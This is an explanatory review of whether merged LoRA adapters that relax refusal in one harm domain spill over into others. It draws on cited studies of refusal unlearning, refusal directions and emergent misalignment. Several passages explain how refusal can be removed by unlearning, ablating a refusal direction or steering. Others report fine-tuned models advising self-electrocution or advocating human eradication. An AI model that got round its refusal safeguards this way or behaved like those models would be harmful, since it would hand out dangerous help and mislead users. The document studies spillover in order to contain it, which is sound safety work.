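# Do Merged Adapters Keep Separate Refusal Boundaries?

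## What does it mean to merge adapters, and what is a refusal boundary?

An adapter is a set of extra weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), tiny compared with the language model it is added to, that changes how the model behaves. Merging combines several adapters, each trained separately on the same model, into one model that has the effects of all of them. An adapter might teach a model a writing style, a programming language, or a company's product catalogue. A relaxation adapter makes a model answer requests in one subject area, or domain, that it would otherwise decline.

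Suppose a provider merges a relaxation adapter for cybersecurity with another for hate speech. The provider wants a model that answers in those two domains and keeps refusing everywhere else. Few researchers have directly tested whether merging produces such a model.

### Refusal, domain by domain

After its main training on text, a language model will continue almost any prompt. Developers then train it further, on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Researchers check how well this refusal training worked by measuring the refusal rate, which is the share of test prompts from a single domain that the model declines.

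A model's refusal boundary is the pattern of its refusal rates across domains. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical set of rates for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available Meta model with 8 billion weights. Before any adapter was added, the model refused 96.4% of expert-level questions on chemical security, 93.3% on biosecurity and 98.0% on cybersecurity, along with 99.3% of a mixed set of harmful instructions on topics such as violence and disinformation. A relaxation adapter for chemistry is intended to bring the chemical rate close to zero without changing the other rates, and any change in those is called spillover.

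The pattern is a coarse description, because two models can both refuse 93% of the biosecurity prompts but not exactly the same ones. It is still a natural place to start, since a provider who grants access by domain needs to know how often a model refuses in each domain.

### What a LoRA adapter adds

The most common type of adapter, and the type that Tan and colleagues merged, is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists mostly of a long stack of weight matrices. Each matrix takes in a list of numbers, the model's internal activations at that point, and gives out another list. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of these matrices. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and learns a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

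W = W₀ + BA

Take a W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a size that occurs throughout the smaller Llama models. It holds 16.8 million weights. For a LoRA adapter of rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so training has to set only 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, fewer by a factor of 256. (Most implementations also multiply BA by a fixed scale factor, which one can treat as part of B.)

The thin shape also affects which inputs the adapter changes. For an input x, the correction is B(Ax). The matrix A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to eight, and B turns those eight into a shift of the output. If all eight are zero, the adapter has no effect. An adapter would therefore affect only its own domain if, at every layer, A produced zeros for every prompt outside that domain. LoRA itself doesn't ensure this. It depends on what the adapter's training rewarded and on how much the activations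 for, say, biosecurity prompts already differ from those for cybersecurity prompts.

### Adding adapters together

The starting point for most merging methods is the task vector: a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. For a LoRA adapter the task vector is simply BA, taken over all the matrices that the adapter modifies. To merge two adapters, one adds both corrections to the original weights:

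W = W₀ + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂

The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each adapter, and each additional adapter adds another term. If both coefficients are 1, the merge is a sum and each adapter acts at full strength. If both are ½, it is an average and each adapter acts at half strength. An average may therefore show little spillover simply because neither adapter has much effect, in which case the cybersecurity professional who asked for access will still run into refusals.

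There is also a wrong way to add LoRA adapters that looks right. One might add the thin matrices first and multiply afterwards, but

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and the last two terms belong to neither adapter. If adapter 1 covers cybersecurity and adapter 2 hate speech, the term B₂A₁ takes what the cybersecurity adapter picks up from a prompt and turns it into the shift that the hate-speech adapter makes. Neither training run produced or checked that connection. A paper or a piece of software that "merges two LoRAs" may mean either operation, and a result about spillover from one need not hold for the other.

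Averaging is the simplest merging method. Two popular refinements try to stop task vectors from interfering with each other. TIES (Yadav et al., 2023) keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, picks the sign (plus or minus) with the greater total magnitude for each weight, and averages only the entries with that sign. DARE (Yu et al., 2024) sets a large random share of each task vector's entries to zero and scales up the rest so that the update stays the same on average. If it drops 90% of the entries, for example, it multiplies the rest by ten. The inventors of both methods wanted merged models to keep several skills, such as mathematics and coding, and neither method uses information about which prompts a model should refuse.

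It is a little surprising that adding weights works, since a neural network is nonlinear and most arbitrary changes to its weights break it. Song and Zheng (2026) survey the explanations in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* and give the most weight to the models' shared starting point. Two models fine-tuned from the same original tend to stay close to each other, in a region of weight space where the points between them also perform well. Their internal units also keep corresponding roles. By contrast, two networks trained from scratch may compute the same thing with their units in a different order, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts.

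Song and Zheng put the closeness argument into a bound. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the full weights of two models and let 𝓛 be the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. Then

𝓛(average of θ₁ and θ₂) − ½[𝓛(θ₁) + 𝓛(θ₂)] ≤ (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L measures how sharply the loss can curve. The closer the two models are, the less an average can hurt. Adapters satisfy the condition about as well as anything does, since they share W₀ exactly and differ only in their small corrections.

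The bound is less reassuring about refusal than it looks, because it covers only the average loss over the inputs used to compute it. A merged model can write good code and essays, and so score well on that average, even if it has stopped refusing in a domain that makes up little or none of the test data. The bound also applies to averaged adapters, while summing two adapters moves the model twice as far from W₀ as averaging them does. Evidence that merging preserves skills is therefore only indirect evidence about refusals, which need to be tested separately.

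Merging is different from switching. A provider could keep the adapters apart and load the cybersecurity adapter for cybersecurity questions and the hate-speech adapter for questions about hate speech. The two would then never act on the same input, and no interaction between them could arise. The price is that something has to decide, for every request, which adapter applies, and a request that touches both domains has no good answer. (Running both adapters side by side and adding their outputs is not an escape, since W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x is the merged model under another name.)

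### Four models to compare

Suppose a merged model refuses only 55% of biosecurity prompts, although nobody trained an adapter for biosecurity. That rate alone doesn't show that merging weakened the model's refusals. The base model may already have had a low refusal rate on biosecurity prompts, or the cybersecurity adapter may have caused the entire drop before the merge.

Sorting this out takes four models: the base model, the base with adapter A alone, the base with adapter B alone, and the base with both merged. (From here on, A and B name whole adapters, not the thin matrices inside one.) One measures the refusal rate of all four on the same prompts. If R stands for the refusal rate in a domain that neither adapter targets, adapter A's own spillover is R(A) − R(base), and likewise for B. If the two effects simply add up, the merged model's rate should be

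R(A) + R(B) − R(base)

and whatever separates the measured rate from this prediction is the excess spillover, the part that only the merge can account for. Some invented numbers for biosecurity, with A relaxing cybersecurity and B relaxing hate speech, show the possibilities:

| Outcome | Base | A alone | B alone | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries stay separate | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
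| Single-adapter spillovers add up | 95% | 90% | 88% | 83% |
| The merge adds spillover of its own | 95% | 90% | 88% | 55% |

In the bottom row the prediction is 83%, so 28 of the 40 points lost are excess. In a worse case, the row would read 95%, 95%, 95% and 55%. The merge would fail even though each adapter passed on its own, so someone who tested only the single adapters would have no warning.

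The merged rate can also exceed the prediction, for instance because averaging the adapters halved each one. The single-adapter models should therefore run at the same coefficients as the merge. If the merge uses ½ for each adapter, A alone should also be tested at ½.

The same four models can also be used to check the target domains. Adapter B might undo part of what adapter A did and make the merged model refuse cybersecurity questions again. That would be a failure of usefulness more than of safety, but the user who was supposed to get access would notice it first.

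### Why anyone would want this

The argument for relaxing refusals is that the harm of some requests depends on who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but someone who wants a virus to escape immunity might need it too. A model that receives only the text has to treat both alike, so it will either refuse the researcher or help the attacker.

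Wybitul proposes looking beyond the text to the user's credentials. Experts sort sensitive material into categories by domain and level of risk, and the model refuses these categories by default. Users unlock moderate-risk categories with an identity check and high-risk ones with something like a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates the one-time cost of an identity check at under $2 per user. Even a crude version that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, by Wybitul's estimate.

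Such a scheme needs a way to give different users different models, or at least different behaviour. Wybitul rejects training a separate model for each level of authorisation as impractical, because a provider might have to maintain dozens of variants. Wybitul does not discuss merged adapters as an alternative, but does discuss specialised modules inside one model, which are still untested, and separate classifiers that check the output.

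A hospital's security team may need only the cybersecurity domain open, while a biodefence laboratory may need biosecurity and chemistry, and an agency that moderates online content may need hate speech and disinformation. With ten domains, each either open or closed, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Tan and colleagues' main argument for training one adapter per domain and adding adapters on demand is that the number of combinations grows so quickly. Ten training runs then replace 1,023, because the remaining combination is the unmodified base model, which needs no further training.

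Testing is harder to reduce. If spillovers add up, the provider can use measurements on the ten single adapters to predict how every merge will behave and which combinations will go too far. If merges produce spillover of their own, the provider has to test the combinations themselves, starting with 45 pairs and 120 triples. Much of the practical appeal of merging therefore depends on whether spillovers add up.

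Merged adapters would also lose one advantage of Wybitul's separate models, which lack the knowledge their users aren't allowed to have. A relaxation adapter is applied to a base model that already has all the knowledge but refuses to share it. If relaxing refusals in one area also relaxed them in another, the model could reveal knowledge the user isn't allowed to have.

### What developers do now

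Some access to AI models already depends on verified identity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in either field can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for security professionals adjusts the safeguards across three tiers, which range from everyday defence to attacks on critical infrastructure that its operators have authorised. In June 2026, AiNews reported that Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a Fable model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on.

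Much of this adjustment happens outside the model. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) promises approved users "reduced blocking classifiers", meaning looser settings on the separate systems that screen requests and answers. When the company launched an earlier Fable in June, its safeguards sent queries on some topics to a different model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This is closer to switching than to merging.

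OpenAI does some of both. According to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), vetted defenders who use the ordinary GPT-5.5 get fewer refusals from classifiers, and the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive about security work. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reported that a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, followed in November.

The two layers, the model's own refusals and the outside classifiers, can block different requests. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards switched on. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, but every version with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused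 all of them without the classifiers. An adapter changes only the model's own refusals, so classifiers that stay on could catch some of its spillover but also hide it from anyone who tests only the finished product.

Neither Anthropic's guide to its verification programme nor OpenAI's account of trusted access mentions adapters or merging. OpenAI's permissive cyber model is the closest in purpose to a relaxation adapter, but OpenAI does not say whether it trained all of the model's weights or only a small add-on. The evidence on merged relaxation adapters comes from openly available models with 7 to 14 billion weights, far smaller than the models these programmes offer.

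## Does an adapter that relaxes one domain stay inside it before any merge?

An adapter that relaxes refusal in one domain rarely affects only that domain. When researchers test other domains, refusal usually falls in at least one of them, by anywhere from a few percentage points to most of its original level. The size of the drop depends heavily on whether the training penalised changes outside the target domain. These results provide the "A alone" and "B alone" baselines for measuring excess spillover after a merge.

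### Unlearning refusal in one domain

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) lowered refusal in one domain at a time in two open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then tested seven domains. Their method, refusal unlearning, takes prompts in the target domain that the model refuses and trains the model to be less likely to give those refusals. It needs no examples of harmful answers. In its basic form it uses no prompts from other domains, so nothing in the training discourages the effect from spreading to them.

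The table gives refusal scores for Mistral on a scale from 0 to 100. "Retained refusals" means that the training data also included refusals from the other domains.

| Test domain | Original | Cybersecurity adapter | Physical-safety adapter | Physical safety, retained refusals | Physical safety, fine-tuned with retained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 69.5 | 99 |
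| Physical safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 27.7 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 96 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 94 | 97.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 53.1 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 | 18 | 43 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 22.8 |

The cybersecurity adapter lowered physical safety by 30 points and medical and legal questions by about six, and hardly changed the other domains. On Qwen, cybersecurity itself fell from 93 to 10, while physical safety lost only seven points and sensitive content about ten. The effect therefore spreads to particular neighbouring domains, which differ somewhat between models.

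The physical-safety adapter was much worse at staying inside its domain, and refusal fell in every other domain. Cybersecurity refusal fell 57 points, as much as physical-safety refusal, and because it started lower, it ended at 10, compared with 36.6 for physical safety. The adapter therefore left the model more willing to answer cybersecurity requests, which it was not meant to affect, than physical-safety ones.

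Qwen showed much the same pattern for this target (cybersecurity fell from 93 to 13 and bias from 100 to 62), but Mushtaq and colleagues retrained all of its weights instead of using an adapter. They did this because LoRA training had led Qwen to write its refusals as computer code, such as a function that always returns "False".

### Is "safety" simply too broad a target?

The paper calls the second target just "safety", which makes the result sound inevitable. If a model stops refusing requests on safety grounds, one would expect it to stop making its other refusals too.

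Mushtaq and colleagues had GPT-3.5 sort prompts from public benchmarks into categories and trained on the 637 it labelled as physical safety. Cybersecurity, bias and privacy were separate categories. The physical safety category is still broad, ranging from instructions for a nail bomb to whether to put a fork in a wall socket. Each prompt also got only one label, so the training set probably includes some that touch on a second domain. That may account for part of the spillover, but it seems unlikely that a few such prompts removed 85% of the cybersecurity refusals.

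A better test is whether one can restore the other refusals without losing the intended change in the target domain. Mushtaq and colleagues mixed in prompts from the other domains paired with refusals, and some harmless instructions. For the unlearning adapter, this brought the cybersecurity score back to 69.5, slightly above its original level. Bias recovered only to 56.5, and privacy and medical questions also stayed well below their original scores.

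The last column of the table shows a more encouraging result from ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers (here from a different model) instead of unlearning its refusals. With retained refusals, this adapter's cybersecurity score rose from 17 to 99 and its bias score from 45 to 96, while physical safety stayed low at 27.7. So spillover can be avoided even with a broad target, at least in this model.

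The repair also caused spillover in the cautious direction. The original model refused 67% of the cybersecurity prompts and the repaired one refused 99%, which would make it less useful to security professionals. Mistral's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 59.1% to 56.1%, though most of that loss had already occurred without the retained refusals. With Qwen, where the training changed all the weights, the best repair left refusal rates at 75% for cybersecurity and 85% for bias, and MMLU fell from 71.7% to 63%.

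### Training an adapter to leave other prompts alone

Tan and colleagues' method, PALETTE, trains adapters with a penalty that keeps their corrections near zero on prompts outside the target domain. Standard LoRA training has no such penalty.

Training sets a goal for the activations that leave one block of the network. For prompts in the target domain, the goal is the original activations plus a shift along a refusal direction, towards answering. For all other prompts, harmful or harmless, the goal is the original activations unchanged. The loss is the squared distance between the actual activations and the goal, so it increases when the adapter alters activations outside its domain. This encourages off-domain neutrality, the property that an adapter barely changes activations on such prompts. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not guarantee this property, especially for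 prompts unlike those in the training set.

The experiments on single adapters used 1,186 harmful prompts in five domains, a fifth for training and the rest for testing. The table below gives refusal rates for Llama 3.1 8B in per cent. The last two columns give the average drop, in percentage points, across the four domains that each adapter should have left unchanged, for PALETTE and for ordinary fine-tuning.

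| Target domain | Violence | Hate | Disinformation | Sexual content | Illegal activity | Average loss elsewhere | Same, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 100 | – | – |
| Violence | 15.6 | 93.4 | 85.7 | 89.4 | 85.2 | 11.2 | 44.3 |
| Hate | 97.6 | 10.3 | 85.7 | 94.7 | 94.4 | 6.5 | 16.9 |
| Disinformation | 95.2 | 90.6 | 15.3 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 8.1 | 13.7 |
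| Sexual content | 95.2 | 91.5 | 87.8 | 15.7 | 94.4 | 7.5 | 17.2 |
| Illegal activity | 81.9 | 94.3 | 86.7 | 89.5 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 37.5 |

These adapters stayed within their domains far better than the physical-safety adapter did, although the two studies used different models, prompts and ways of detecting a refusal. All 20 off-target refusal rates still fell, by nine points on average, so a provider who merged two of these adapters would start with losses that neither was meant to cause.

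PALETTE's apparent clear win over fine-tuning is against a weak baseline. Llama scored 63.6% on MMLU before training, while the fine-tuned versions scored between 29% and 32%, where guessing gets 25%. Their scores on school mathematics problems fell from 76% to below 30%. Models this badly damaged are poor evidence of how careful fine-tuning affects refusals. Mushtaq and colleagues stopped training before general ability suffered, and their fine-tuned cybersecurity adapter for Mistral left the model's MMLU score unchanged. The adapter lowered physical safety from 94 to 75, which is a fairer picture of ordinary fine-tuning, though it comes from only one model.

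A second reason for caution is that the prompts used to teach the adapter what to leave alone came from the same five domains as the test prompts. Low spillover on the test prompts shows that the adapter generalised to new prompts in familiar domains. A provider would also want to know whether it spills over into domains that nobody thought to include.

### What leaks when the questions need expertise

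The tests on dangerous technical knowledge are closer to what a provider would worry about. Tan and colleagues took questions from WMDP, a benchmark of expert-level questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and removed the answer options so the model had to respond in its own words. They kept 590 questions that an older Llama model refused. Besides refusal, they measured how often the new model answered correctly, counting a refusal as wrong. Each cell below gives the refusal rate in per cent, followed by the percentage of questions answered correctly in brackets.

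| Adapter | Chemical | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 (2) | 93.3 (5) | 98.0 (1) | 99.3 |
| Chemical | 7.2 (51) | 75.2 (18) | 98.7 (1) | 97.7 |
| Biosecurity | 87.7 (7) | 10.1 (66) | 97.5 (1) | 95.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5 (4) | 85.4 (11) | 2.9 (45) | 85.2 |

With the chemical adapter, refusal on biosecurity fell by 18 points and correct biosecurity answers rose from 5% to 18%. The leaked answers were good ones. The model answered about 25% of the biosecurity questions, and 18% of the total were correct, so it got roughly 73% of those it attempted right. The same calculation for the adapter that was meant to open biosecurity also gives about 73%. (The questions that slipped through may have been easier ones, so the match is suggestive only.)

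Conditional activation steering, the main alternative tested, relaxed refusal outside the target domain more than the adapters did. It changes the model's activations at run time, and only when a prompt resembles the target domain. When Tan and colleagues used it to relax refusal in chemistry, refusal also fell to 46% on biosecurity and 50% on cybersecurity. Across the domains where the models should still have refused, the steered models answered 41% of questions correctly on average, compared with 7% for models with adapters.

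The effects on other domains were also uneven. The chemistry adapter lowered refusals of biosecurity requests by 18 points, while the biosecurity adapter lowered refusals of chemistry requests by only nine. The cybersecurity adapter barely changed refusals of chemistry requests but lowered refusals of general harmful requests by 14 points, more than either of the other adapters did. Testing the cybersecurity adapter only on chemistry and biosecurity would have missed its largest effect outside its own domain.

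### Losing refusals is different from turning malicious

Mushtaq and colleagues call the falls in other domains "emergent misalignment", a term most researchers use for something else. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a rise in misaligned behaviour outside the training domain that is caused by fine-tuning and not explained by a loss of ability. In the original case, which the paper describes, training GPT-4o only on insecure code led it to tell users to electrocute themselves and to advocate eradicating humanity, in answer to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

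In refusal spillover, the model stops declining harmful requests, whereas in emergent misalignment it can propose something harmful even when the request is innocent. For example, a user might ask for a quick way to make money, and the model suggests robbing a bank.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, but it was not broadly malicious. After they trained it on incorrect advice in a single field, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training. A model can therefore lack refusals without being malicious, and losing refusals is not a necessary step toward becoming malicious.

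Mushtaq and colleagues' bias questions describe an ambiguous situation, such as two people of different religions running from the scene of a bombing, and ask who was probably guilty. A good answer is that nobody can tell. The judge checked whether the response was biased, not whether the model declined, so the drop from 96.5 to 39.5 means that the model began to accuse people on the basis of religion. That is a change in conduct as much as a loss of refusal, which may be why bias was harder to repair by unlearning with retained refusals. To avoid mixing conduct with refusal, Domingues and colleagues report refusal separately from eight kinds of bad behaviour and leave out test items from the training domain. Across eight models and 13 training sets, they found that models with similar overall misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways.

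Emergent misalignment is still a useful related case because researchers have studied its spread in more detail. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a LoRA adapter on bad answers from each of the 12 combinations and tested each adapter on all 12. Misalignment spread easily between domains but less easily between tasks. For example, an adapter trained on bad medical tutoring tended to harm finance tutoring more than medical summaries.

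They got a sharper result with a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences, where they could control how similar the domains were. Training on the "wrong" answer in one domain raised the rate of wrong answers on the same task by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the first. The rate barely rose on one task with a different structure.

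If changes in refusal spread in the same way, an adapter that relaxes one domain would likely relax others too, because all such adapters train much the same task, answering requests the model would normally decline, and differ only in subject. But the analogy is loose. Askin and colleagues left refusals out of their misalignment rate, so their figures can't show what happened to refusal, and in Tan and colleagues' tests most of the effect did stay within the subject.

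The subject of the training data also plays a part in emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the activations of the model before training. Closer prompts tended to get more malicious answers from the trained model, with an average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is for averages over groups of prompts at the best-performing layer, so it overstates how well distance could predict a single answer. Format mattered too. With the content unchanged, training data written as code caused about half as much misalignment on average as data written as requests for advice. This fits with Askin and colleagues' finding if prompts that ask for the same kind of response lie close together in the model's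 activations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before training could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

Misalignment seems easier to repair than refusals. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, good answers from almost any domain and task brought misalignment close to zero. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly quick recovery came largely from differences in the length of the training responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

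### What predicts spillover

The most useful predictor so far of whether an adapter stays inside its domain is whether its training included refusals from the closest domains, especially refusals of the prompts it was most likely to start answering. Tan and colleagues find these prompts by training briefly and checking which off-target prompts have moved furthest towards an answer, then include them in the full training run. Skipping this step for the hate adapter lowered refusal on disinformation from 85.7% to 63.2% and on illegal activity from 94.4% to 85.2%, but left refusal on violence unchanged at 97.6%.

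A related test left one off-target domain at a time out of the training data. Refusals still held in most of the omitted domains. The exceptions were domains closely related to the target, such as disinformation when the adapter relaxed refusals on hate. This partly answers the worry about omitted domains, since a domain may be safe without training examples if it is distant from the target, but not if it is close.

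The selection matters because the refusal direction isn't specific to one domain. When Tan and colleagues applied the hate shift to every prompt, without training an adapter to confine it, refusal fell below 5% in all five domains. Whatever limits the hate adapter's effect to hate prompts therefore comes from its training examples.

Doubling the share of off-target examples raised the rate of correct refusals from 92.1% to 96.4%, but the adapter also relaxed refusals less often in its own domain, where the rate of correct answers fell from 89.6% to 83.9%.

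*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that fine-tuning all of a model's weights on harmless data weakens refusal more than LoRA does on the same model. Even training on school mathematics problems weakened refusal in one 13-billion-weight model. Some of what looks like spillover from a relaxation adapter may therefore be a general effect of fine-tuning. A control adapter trained on harmless data and tested on the same prompts would test this, but Mushtaq and colleagues' comparisons don't include one.

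The overlaps between domains are consistent enough across models to plan around. In all four language models that Tan and colleagues tested, the violence adapter did the most damage to refusals about illegal activity, lowering them by 15 to 24 points. In three of the four, the illegal-activity adapter did the most damage to refusals about violence. The chemistry adapter also weakens refusals about biosecurity, and the hate adapter weakens refusals about disinformation. A provider could guess these pairs and check them first, but the cybersecurity adapter's effect on general harmful requests is harder to guess.

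Researchers can also look for overlap between domains inside the model before training anything. Mushtaq and colleagues computed a direction in Mistral's activations for each target domain and checked how strongly prompts from the other domains aligned with it at an early layer. The cybersecurity direction overlapped most with physical-safety prompts, and the physical-safety direction overlapped with prompts from all the other domains. The spillover followed the same pattern, but with only two targets and one layer, this is closer to an illustration than a test. Li and colleagues' distance measure is supported by more data, but that data covers malicious answers rather than lost refusals. Trying it on relaxation adapters would take little compute, since the measure needs only the original model and the two sets of prompts.

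Overlap may depend on the model's earlier training as well as on the subjects. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers trained models on two simple copying tasks, then taught them to refuse one. Refusal spread substantially to the other task if the original training had balanced the two, but spread little if it had not. Models that read images as well as text may also be harder to contain. When Tan and colleagues applied their method to a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind, each adapter lowered scores in the other domains by an average of 19 points, about twice the figure for Llama. They suspect this happened because categories in the test set overlap and because such a model divides an image into many uninformative pieces.

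Spillover also occurs when an edit adds refusals. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, edited Llama 3.1 8B to refuse more requests about crime, and its refusal rate on these rose from 42% to 84%. Its refusal rate also rose, from 32% to 84%, on a general set of jailbreak prompts, which use tricks to get around refusals. Many of those prompts probably involve crime, so part of that rise was intended. But the edit changed only the small share of weights that mattered most for refusing crime requests, and they found that the categories shared many of these weights.

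## Do refusals in different domains share the same machinery?

Refusals in different domains seem to share part of their machinery. When a model refuses requests about hate speech, crime or weapons, it seems to produce the refusal through largely the same late steps. The earlier steps, which detect the kind of harm a request involves, differ more between domains. This would explain both why relaxation adapters tend to spill over into other domains and why careful training can prevent most of the spillover. The evidence comes from experiments on the activations of ordinary models and from research on emergent misalignment, and almost none of it involves merged adapters.

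### The single refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) links refusal to one direction in the space of a model's activations. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find it by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. Strengthening this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones, with little effect on most tests of general ability.

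This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the direction and refusal changed with it. If they had found only that refused prompts score high along the direction, the evidence would have been correlational, since the score might be a by-product of something else.

If a single quantity controlled refusal, a model would have no separate refusal boundaries inside it. It would refuse whenever that quantity was high, and an adapter could relax one domain only by lowering the quantity for prompts from that domain alone. This account fits well with Tan and colleagues' finding that the hate shift nearly abolished refusal in all five domains when they applied it to every prompt.

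### Several directions, and what makes them independent

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. A direction qualified if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and if removing it made the model answer harmful prompts without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. They found that these directions form cones, in which any non-negative mix of a few perpendicular directions also controls refusal. Every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported higher-dimensional cones better.

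Perpendicular directions sound independent, and within a single layer they are. Let r and v be perpendicular directions of length one, so that r·v = 0. Removing v from an activation x leaves the amount of r unchanged:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x − (v·x)(r·v) = r·x

But the next layers are nonlinear, and one may use v as an input and write its output along r. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the averaged one. Removing either direction weakened the other in the later layers.

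They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the model's activations unchanged at every layer considered. Several directions came close to this standard and still controlled refusal, though each additional one had a weaker effect. Removing several together had more effect than removing one, which suggests they work through different mechanisms.

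The experiments don't support assigning one of these mechanisms to each domain. The search was for directions that control refusal of harmful prompts in general, so it could find several directions that produce the same refusal, but it was not designed to find separate ones for hate speech and biosecurity. The warning about perpendicular directions still applies to proposals to keep adapters apart by making their weights orthogonal.

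### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds are refusals of harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes. In others, the model declines because a request is incomplete, needs abilities the model lacks, or treats the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, a typical pair of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions computed from different prompts of the same kind had an average similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between kinds.

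The range of 0.4 to 0.6 makes harm domains look more separate than they are, because it mixes different subjects with different reasons for refusing. The four harm categories that Joad and colleagues took from one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, lie much closer together:

| | Hate speech | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Crime | 0.92 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
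| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Unqualified advice | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

Some of this similarity arises because each direction is calculated relative to the same pool of harmless prompts. The shared pool can't explain the whole pattern, since the direction for incomplete requests used it too.

Joad and colleagues then strengthened each of the 11 directions in turn. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse nearly all prompts, including harmless ones. The researchers describe this as a single control knob, with the choice of direction mainly affecting how the model words its refusal. At moderate strength, the directions differed in how often they made Gemma refuse harmless prompts. At one setting, the hate-speech direction made it refuse 65% of them and the incomplete-request direction 38%, while both made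 it refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts.

Removing directions gave a more mixed result. When Joad and colleagues removed one general safety direction from Gemma, the model no longer refused any of the test prompts on hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics. It still refused between 34% and 45% of the incomplete, ambiguous or impossible requests, all of which it had refused before. This is causal evidence that refusals across harm domains share a component that other kinds of refusal depend on less.

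The direction computed from hate speech alone was far weaker. Removing it reversed 0.4% of refusals in Gemma, 6.5% in Qwen and 19% in Llama across a mixed set of prompts. This need not contradict Tan and colleagues' hate shift, because the operations differ. Removal sets one component of the activations to zero and leaves in place whatever else supports refusal, while a shift can push that component well past zero and overwhelm the rest. Tan and colleagues' adapters are trained to reproduce a shift, so they should behave more like a shift than a removal.

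### A shared core and specific features

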